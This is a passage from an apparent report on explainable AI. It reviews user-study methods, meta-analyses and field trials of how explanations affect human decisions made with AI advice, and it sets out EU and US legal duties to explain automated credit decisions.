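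The reviews agree that most research on explanations never tests them on people. Practitioners rarely do so either. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 12% had run a user study in the project they described, while 44% had compared the explanations with what experts already knew. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge can be misleading, because an explanation that matches expert opinion may be plausible without being faithful to the model.

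### Too few people, or the wrong ones

Before running a test, researchers can work out how many people they need, which they call a *power analysis*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 12.4 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *d* is the difference to detect. Baer and colleagues expected a standard deviation of 17.3 points and wanted to detect a difference of 8.6, which requires 50 people per group. Detecting 5 points would require about 150. In the event, scores in the group with correct heatmaps varied more than they had planned for, which probably contributed to the inconclusive comparison with the 85% group.

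Few researchers make this calculation. Peters and Carman found that 88% of the 220 papers gave no reason for their sample size. Even so, 68% drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general, or wrote as if their results held everywhere. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 did not report a sample size at all.

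Participants are often unlike the people who will use the explanations. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or online crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Sample size was less of a problem, since the average experiment had about 309 participants. Tests on professionals have more suitable participants but too few of them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists one with nine air traffic controllers and another with ten university decision-makers and 42 students.

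Results from crowd workers could lead a bank to underestimate or overestimate how much explanations would help its loan officers. A crowd worker loses little by accepting bad advice, and Raees and Papangelis report that people rely less blindly on an AI when they have something to lose from a mistake. An experienced loan officer may also spot an explanation that makes no financial sense. But an officer with forty applications to finish by the evening may read explanations less carefully than a volunteer in a 20-minute experiment. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for comparing two layouts of the same explanation, but a poor substitute for loan officers when the bank wants to know whether its lending will improve.

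Nationality may also affect which explanations work for people. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. They cite psychological research showing that many people in non-Western countries explain things differently from many people in Western countries. An insurer in Jakarta can't assume that an explanation format that worked for American volunteers will work for its customers.

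Some tests would prove little no matter who took part. Suh and colleagues found studies that only asked people whether a system was explainable, and others that compared a new explanation with one full of grammatical errors. Most of the better experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether people learn a model's weaknesses over several months or gradually stop reading its explanations. These experiments also usually have one right answer per case. Raees and Papangelis point out that this doesn't suit generative AI, where a drafted letter can be partly right and the user can edit it instead of accepting or rejecting it.

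## What happens when people decide with explanations

In the previous section's invented trial, loan officers were right 81% of the time both with and without explanations. In real experiments, explanations have sometimes helped a lot, sometimes changed nothing and sometimes made decisions worse. A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many such experiments to estimate the average effect.

### The average gain

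*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments in which people chose between fixed options and researchers could score their answers as right or wrong. Some experiments compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who worked unaided, and others compared them to people who received AI advice without explanations.

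The experiments used different tasks and scales, so Haag converted each result into a *standardised mean difference* (SMD):

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of people's scores

If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 would mean that explanations raise accuracy by 5 points. The last column of this table expresses each SMD as the chance that a random person from the group with explanations outscores a random person from the group without them, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

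| Explained AI compared with | SMD (95% confidence interval) | Gain in the loan example | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 points | 64% |
| AI-only support | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 points | 53% |
| AI-only support, low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.5 points | 51% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer, and the explanation adds little. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.52, but a bank that already shows its officers the model's recommendations should expect a gain closer to 0.09 from adding explanations. By the previous section's formula for a one-sided test, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a difference that small. The more common two-sided test would need nearly 2,000 in each group, so few companies could detect the difference among their own staff.

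The last row of the table comes from Haag's check on the quality of the experiments, which used a standard checklist for randomised trials. The checklist covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they reported only some of their results. Compared with AI-only support, the average gain was 0.28 in experiments at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall gain to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. The larger benefit over no help did not shrink in this way, and was 0.62 in the low-risk experiments.

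The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with AI-only support, the SMD was 0.11 for attribution scores and similar methods, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The types may still differ in how well they work. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so counterfactuals could do moderate harm or good.

An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. When Haag removed five unusual results from the comparison with AI-only support, the average hardly changed, but most of the unexplained variation between experiments disappeared. In a few settings, explanations had evidently worked much better or worse than usual. Haag also counted only right answers, so the analysis would miss changes in reliance that cancel out, as they did in the loan officers' trial.

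### People and AI together

People who decide with an AI's help may do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone.

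Explanations did not significantly affect either result. This is weaker evidence on the value of explanations than Haag's, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these could have differed in many ways. Haag's comparisons are between groups in the same experiment.

People and AI together did better than either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

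| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding whether to overrule the AI.

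They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on relative ability and the division of work. That advice is reasonable if the average applies everywhere, but trials with factory workers, retail staff and start-up screeners have produced very different results.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. The researchers recruited all 56 workers available on one shift and randomly assigned them to two groups.

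1. Each worker looked at 200 photographs of printed circuit boards. Of these boards, 28 had defects, such as a missing component.
2. Both groups saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The instructions explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.
3. One group also saw a heatmap that highlighted areas where the board appeared to differ from a faultless one.
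4. Workers approved or rejected each board. They had 35 minutes in total, or about 10 seconds per photograph.

Senoner and colleagues report in the preprint that both groups also had a reference photograph of a faultless board. This was normal practice at the factory.

The researchers excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board. They scored the remaining 48 on *balanced accuracy*:

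½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

A worker who approved everything would be right 86% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
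| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They helped workers accept good advice and reject bad advice, and they didn't slow workers down, since both groups took about five seconds per board.

The AI's scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The average worker who saw only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, while the average worker with heatmaps overruled about 3. On the five wrong predictions, workers with heatmaps made only about half a mistake fewer on average. So nearly all the reduction in the number of mistakes came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions.

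This makes the result a weaker case for human oversight. Siemens could have done better than the workers who had only the score by automatically rejecting every board that scored below 90. Even with heatmaps, the workers' average was only 0.7 points above the AI's. Telling the workers how accurate the AI was might also have stopped some of them from overruling it, even without heatmaps.

The heatmap also showed workers where to look, which the score did not. The trial cannot separate the benefit of knowing where to look from the benefit of understanding why the AI gave a low score. The difference may not matter to a factory manager, but if most of the benefit came from knowing where to look, the result is weak evidence about explanations that don't point at anything, such as a list of reasons for refusing a loan.

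### Chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel trial online in 2024 with 113 US radiologists. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions, and decided whether a lesion was visible. One group saw an AI score, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to it.

| | Radiologists with score only | Radiologists with score and heatmap | AI by itself |
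|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.3. The radiologists detected no more lesions with heatmaps than without, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. The average radiologist reported lesions on about 14 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays with only the score and on about 10 with heatmaps.

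Unlike the factory workers, radiologists with heatmaps overruled the AI less often when it was wrong, so overreliance rose from 42% to 49%. Each radiologist saw only about five wrong predictions, so this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

Accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. The heatmaps led the average radiologist to follow about four more of the 45 correct predictions and to make about 0.3 more mistakes on the five wrong ones. The gain in accuracy is clear, but a hospital that relied on its radiologists to catch the AI's errors would have some reason to worry.

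### Stock allocation at Tapestry

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a readable model, rather than a black box with an added explanation. The participants were employees of a fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

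For half of the decisions, these employees, called allocators, received recommendations from a readable algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model they couldn't follow, which used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays.

The allocators accepted the black box's recommendations more often than the readable algorithm's. They also performed better with the black box, even though DeStefano and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similarly good. Brown reports that when allocators overruled the readable algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue.

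DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They found that allocators who received a surprising recommendation from the readable algorithm tried to work out what had gone wrong. The allocators often made up a story that connected recent sales to the recommendation, then used it as a reason to change the recommendation. The researchers call this *overconfident troubleshooting*, because the allocators thought they understood the situation better than they did.

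In an invented example, a shop sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the past three weeks, and the algorithm gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends sending 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.6, or about 16 handbags. The allocator sees that most of this figure comes from the week with 20 sales, remembers a street festival that week and sends 11 instead. This corrects a real weakness in the formula if the festival caused the extra sales, but the shop runs out of handbags if the cause was a new advertisement. Seeing exactly how the algorithm reached 16 doesn't tell her which of the two caused the extra sales.

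Allocators could not examine the black box's reasoning in this way. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the model, and the interviews suggest this made them more willing to accept its advice. DeStefano and colleagues call this *social proofing*.

The trial is hard to interpret as a test of readability because the two algorithms also differed in who had helped to build them and in the data they used. A company could reasonably respond by keeping the readable model and involving allocators in its development. The trial also doesn't show that readable models generally lead to worse decisions. If the formula had contained a serious mistake, the same questioning might have saved money.

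### Screening start-ups at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, receives more applications each year than its staff can comfortably screen. In 2024 it worked with researchers to test whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could help with screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the design of the test.

They chose 48 applications at random from 531 entries to a competition on health equity. Screeners had to reject an application if it failed any of five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three of these objective: whether the product had reached at least the prototype stage, whether it addressed the competition's question, and whether it used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's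 time.

Each of the 228 screeners worked under two of three conditions, in random order. The first condition included no AI recommendation. The second showed whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the application on each criterion. The third added a written rationale of around 200 words. Screeners could always read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

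The researchers did not assume that these rationales accurately described how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The trial therefore tests how persuasive written rationales are, and is not evidence about heatmaps or attribution scores.

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations. The first column covers decisions they made without seeing those recommendations, so any agreement was independent.

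| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of GPT-4's influence on screeners came from its recommendations. Adding rationales had no effect on how often screeners followed a recommendation to pass an application, and a small effect on how often they followed one to fail it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an application on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference when the grounds were objective.

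The additional compliance did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 3,002 decisions and found that screeners did better with AI than without it, but no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. It also found some evidence that the rationales led screeners to reject unconventional applications with high potential.

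A later version of the research concluded that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not (quoted in Wright 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Screeners who saw rationales rejected more applications that an independent expert panel wanted to advance, and were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong. In both versions, rationales were no improvement on bare recommendations, but the versions differ on whether screeners who saw rationales still did better than those with no AI. The evidence that rationales add no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

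The expert panel's view is also only an opinion about which ideas deserve a closer look, and nobody knows yet which of these start-ups will succeed. Wright describes the screeners as experienced, but 156 of the 228 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit.

### Skin lesions and biased lenders

Persuasive explanations may mislead doctors too. DHInsights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. The results suggested that adding an explanation could do more harm than good in some situations.

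Most experiments show participants the explanation, but at work people can often choose whether to open it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI that predicted borrowers' risk of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most money. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

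Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since people who don't open the explanation can follow a biased model without feeling guilty. In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions by adding to what they already knew.

Bank officers given an "explain" button could therefore rarely press it, especially if the bank pays them by results. Chan's experiment also shows a weakness in judging explanations by accuracy alone. An officer who refuses to charge a woman more because of her sex may make less profitable decisions, and a test that counted only repayments would make the explanation look harmful.

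### Can people check the answer?

These differences may exist because explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. A Siemens worker could compare the highlighted part of a board with the reference photograph and see whether a component was missing or the heatmap had highlighted a speck of dust. She didn't have to trust the AI or understand how it worked.

A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray just as quickly, but may still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion. The radiologists had no lesion-free image of the same patient's lungs to compare the X-ray with. This uncertainty may be why the heatmap didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes.

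At Tapestry, allocators could check the readable algorithm's arithmetic but not whether its forecast was right, because next week's sales hadn't happened yet. They may have mistaken their understanding of the formula for knowledge about demand.

In the MIT Solve trial, rationales increased screeners' compliance with GPT-4's recommendations mainly on the subjective criteria, where screeners couldn't check them. A screener who reads that a product has no prototype can search the application for one, but there is no similar way to check a claim that an application isn't good enough. Screeners who clicked around the page more also overruled GPT-4 more often when it recommended rejection on objective grounds, particularly when they had seen a rationale. But the researchers did not control how much people clicked, and screeners who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to find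 evidence against it.

Checkability fits these results well, but it is an explanation after the fact. None of the trials was designed to vary it, and they differed in the AI, the people and the kind of explanation. The MIT Solve results show where rationales persuade people, but not that checkable rationales improve decisions. A better test would be to give some Siemens workers heatmaps without the reference photograph. If the heatmaps worked because workers could check them, these workers should benefit less.

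Haag offers a related account based on *cognitive fit theory*, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits their task. The same type of explanation could then help with one task and hinder another. Haag cites an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed information about investments and sometimes led them to worse decisions. The theory could account for why no type of explanation is clearly best, but it is hard to test unless researchers say in advance which forms suit which tasks.

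Lending is more like Tapestry's problem than Siemens's, because nobody can see at the time of the decision whether a borrower will repay. An officer who reads "missed payments +7" can check whether the applicant really missed two payments, and might discover that one belongs to someone else with the same name, but she can't check whether 7 is the right number. So explanations of credit decisions are more likely to help officers find errors in the data than judge whether the model's estimate is right.

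### Does expertise help?

People might need expertise to use explanations well. If so, the many experiments on online volunteers would underestimate how much explanations help professionals.

The trials give little support to this idea. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained online workers, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The two groups' gains in defects found were nearly identical. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI worked together. Although the radiologists had an average of 13.5 years' experience, they overruled at most about half of the AI's mistakes.

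At MIT Solve, the AI had similar effects on experts and non-experts. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were connected to MIT Solve, for example as employees, sponsors or reviewers. Such people know what the programme looks for, but may not be experts in health care.

Expertise can also give people more reasons to overrule good advice. An untrained person at Tapestry would have known nothing about street festivals or last season's handbags, and would probably have accepted the algorithm's figure. But beginners would accept a bad figure just as readily, so this isn't a reason to replace experienced staff with them. Expertise probably matters most when people need it to check the advice, as with an X-ray, and least when anyone can see the answer.

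The benefits of expertise may also change as people use AI for longer. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises the concern that junior staff could lose the work that develops their judgement, and then be unable to recognise when an AI's output is wrong. None of the trials lasted long enough to test this.

### Does time pressure matter?

The Siemens workers had the least time per decision but benefited the most from explanations, even though someone in a hurry might accept an explanation without checking it. They used five of the roughly 10 seconds they had for each board, and the radiologists used about 10 of the 42 seconds they had for each X-ray.

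Whether people have enough time to do the check probably matters more than how much time they have. Five seconds is enough to compare one part of a circuit board with a photograph, but two and a half minutes may be too short to read a start-up's application and verify several claims about it. Screeners at MIT Solve took about as long with rationales as without them, although most people need more than half a minute to read a 200-word rationale. Those who read the rationale in full must have spent less time on something else, most likely the application.

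A company could easily test this by varying the time limit, which none of these trials did. It could also shorten the check by having the rationale cite the page of the application where the prototype should appear. A screener could then look there first, though the citation would not help her judge whether the idea was any good.

### How good is the AI compared with its user?

An explanation that merely persuades people can still improve their decisions if the AI is usually right when they disagree. In the previous section's example of 100 loan applications, the officer and the model initially disagreed on 32. The model was right on 20 of these and the officer on 12.

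Suppose an explanation persuades officers to accept the model's advice in another quarter of each group. They gain 5 right decisions and lose 3, so accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model had been right about 12 and the officers about 20, the same explanation would have lowered accuracy by 2 points.

Persuasion seems to explain the radiologists' results, since they followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The Siemens workers followed it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which persuasion alone cannot explain. A company that wants its staff to catch its model's mistakes should look for the pattern seen in the Siemens workers.

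The effect of an explanation depends on how often the AI is right in the cases where the explanation changes someone's mind, so the AI's overall accuracy is not enough to predict it. GPT-4's bare recommendations improved screening at MIT Solve, so they must have been reasonably good on average. Adding rationales made screeners follow the recommendations more often but brought no further improvement, because the extra compliance was concentrated in rejections, some of which were wrong. A bank could measure the AI's accuracy in the cases where explanations change decisions by recording officers' decisions before and after they open the explanation.

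If the model is much better than the staff, improving its explanations may not be the best way to improve decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of the job it does better and leaving the rest to people. At Siemens, for example, the AI could approve the boards it scores highest, while workers inspect the doubtful ones with heatmaps. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. This result is too uncertain to recommend the approach, but companies could test it alongside explanations.

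## What the law requires a company to explain

EU and US law both entitle people to some explanation of why a lender refused them credit, but a bank can decide whether its loan officers see explanations. These legal duties apply to decisions about people, so they don't require a factory to explain why its AI rejected a circuit board.

### A €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

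An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The company added nothing, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling took no action. CK went to a second court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she should get. The expert said she should get her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

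The second court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a company must give it even if its model is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either one. The bank in the first section could not comply by sending the applicant several hundred decision trees.

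The judges suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual does. They said only that the Austrian court "could" find this sufficient, so companies can't assume a counterfactual will always be enough. Their court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

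The phrase "actually applied" appears to make faithfulness a legal requirement. A convincing letter would not meet that requirement if it described a different calculation from the one the company used. If the assessment that led to CK's refusal differed from the score the company gave her, the company has to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. This procedure partly solves the auditing problem described earlier. Customers who see only decisions and explanations may be unable to check them, but a judge can compare the explanation with the calculation.

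### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision only if it is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates a score and that the lender makes the decision.

The Court of Justice largely rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

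The ruling leaves open how heavily a company must rely on a model before these rules apply. They may still apply to a bank whose loan officer signs off each refusal, especially if the officer almost always accepts the model's recommendation.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive largely avoids this question for consumer loans. Article 18(8), which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. It takes effect through national laws, so lenders need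 to check the rules in each country.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

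It is unclear when people can first use this right. Article 86 falls under the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the act but did not explicitly postpone this article. However, the rules that classify a system like this as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. A customer could argue that she already has the right, while a bank could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk yet.

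The bank's argument seems stronger because the same regulation limits how the act applies to older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the rules begin, the act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a bank keep its current credit model beyond December 2027 without having to give anyone an Article 86 explanation.

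Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little for most consumer loans. It could matter more to job candidates, since the credit directive doesn't cover hiring. If a recruiter rejects a candidate partly because of an AI ranking, the decision may not count as "solely" automated, which the GDPR right requires.

### Specific reasons in the United States

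The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them. The lender usually has 30 days to notify her. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant wouldn't see how a factor, such as the age of her car, relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

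For credit-scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

These two methods closely resemble SHAP, and for a scorecard that just adds up points, SHAP with independent replacement makes the same calculation. The methods differ only in the comparison group, so two lenders could follow the commentary and give the same applicant different reasons. What counts as "substantially similar" is also less clear for a black-box model whose features interact.

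Suppose the bank in the first section uses its attribution scores to choose the reasons it gives. Missed payments (+7), debt (+5), postcode (+3) and time in job (+2) raised the applicant's estimated risk, so the bank could give these four reasons. If postcode is a principal reason, the bank can't replace it with a less awkward one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't avoid giving specific reasons because its model is too complex. In 2023 it added that a lender can't just choose the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason doesn't describe what happened. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on whether either circular is still in force.

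### Rules for controlling models

Other regulators' guidance concerns how a company manages its models, not what it tells customers. The current US guidance on model risk is the Federal Reserve's 2026 revision, described in the first section. A refused applicant can't use it to demand an explanation.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly covers AI. Institutions must assess how risky each model is and apply stricter controls to riskier ones. The guideline gives customers no right to an explanation.

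A readable model or tests across many cases would help a validator working under such guidance more than a local explanation of one refusal would.

### Which methods fit which duties

No rule described here requires a particular explanation method. The table gives a rough match for the duties owed to customers.

| Method | EU duty to explain the logic | US duty to give principal reasons | What would remain missing |
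|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | Partly: they show how much each input contributed | Closest match, with a suitable comparison group | What would have changed the result |
| Counterfactual | Matches the Court of Justice's suggestion | Partly: it identifies a factor that mattered, but perhaps not a principal one | How the model used the other data |
| Sufficient set | Partly: it shows which data settled the decision | Plausible, but one refusal can have several sets | What would have changed the result |
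| Readable model | Strong, if the company describes it in plain words | Strong, because staff can read off the points | Whether the data and the model are right |

The EU duty probably requires a combination of explanations. The bank could tell the applicant which data it used, which factors counted most against her, and one or two changes that would have led to approval. All of this could be accurate without a mathematical proof, because the bank can check each change by running its own model.

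Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a good objection to LIME, which fits a second model to the first, but a weaker one to counterfactuals, because the original model produces the decision for the changed input.

For language models, Leonelli proposes leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. The language model would extract the facts from a document, and the network would calculate the result. A person could then dispute a particular fact or link in the diagram. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably translate text into the network's variables.

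### Getting a better decision or overturning the last one

The applicant needs recourse, a way to get a better decision next time, if she accepts that the bank was right to refuse her, and grounds to contest the refusal if she doesn't. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. In their view, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which justifies a review, though overturning the decision may take more.

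In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanations rarely provide enough information to overturn a decision. They judge each decision by the lender's own standards. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with features *x* will repay, and let τ be the lender's cutoff.

- Correct decision, given the features: lend if *p*(*x*) > τ
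- Actual decision: lend if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

Here *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the data the lender has on file. Either may be wrong. To overturn a refusal on these grounds, the applicant must show that the two decisions differ in her own case.

Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with $200 more income. She objects that she and someone with that income are so alike that they should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it might be the other person's approval. She may also be wrong, because small differences sometimes matter. For example, a lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

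LIME can provide even weaker evidence. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which seems absurd. If the explanation fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for someone like her, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for anchors, which can reveal that a similar applicant's decision was wrong but not that hers was.

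### The case for counterfactuals

These limits concern mistakes about who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside discrimination, for which a counterfactual can be much stronger evidence. Huang and Grote give the example "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." The candidate doesn't have to show that he would have been good at the job, because the employer had no right to let race affect the decision.

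Other cases need more evidence. A discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests to screen candidates centred on Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still need to show that his illness had lowered his result but had little effect on his ability to do the job.

Companies can also compute counterfactuals without examining the model's internal workings, and most people find them easy to understand. But the counterfactuals that help someone contest a decision are usually different from those that help her get a better one next time. Forbidding the software to change her age keeps its advice realistic, but it would also hide a counterfactual showing that the model had refused her because of her age.

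Discrimination can also depend on combinations of attributes. Being white or being a man might not have helped a candidate on its own, even if being a white man would have. Huang and Grote point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,023 combinations, which a computer could test quickly for an ordinary credit model. The harder problem is that the company chooses which results to report and has little reason to pick those that would help someone challenge it.

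A counterfactual can also miss discrimination if the model never receives the applicant's race. Changing her race would then not affect the model's output, even if the model uses her postcode as a substitute for race.

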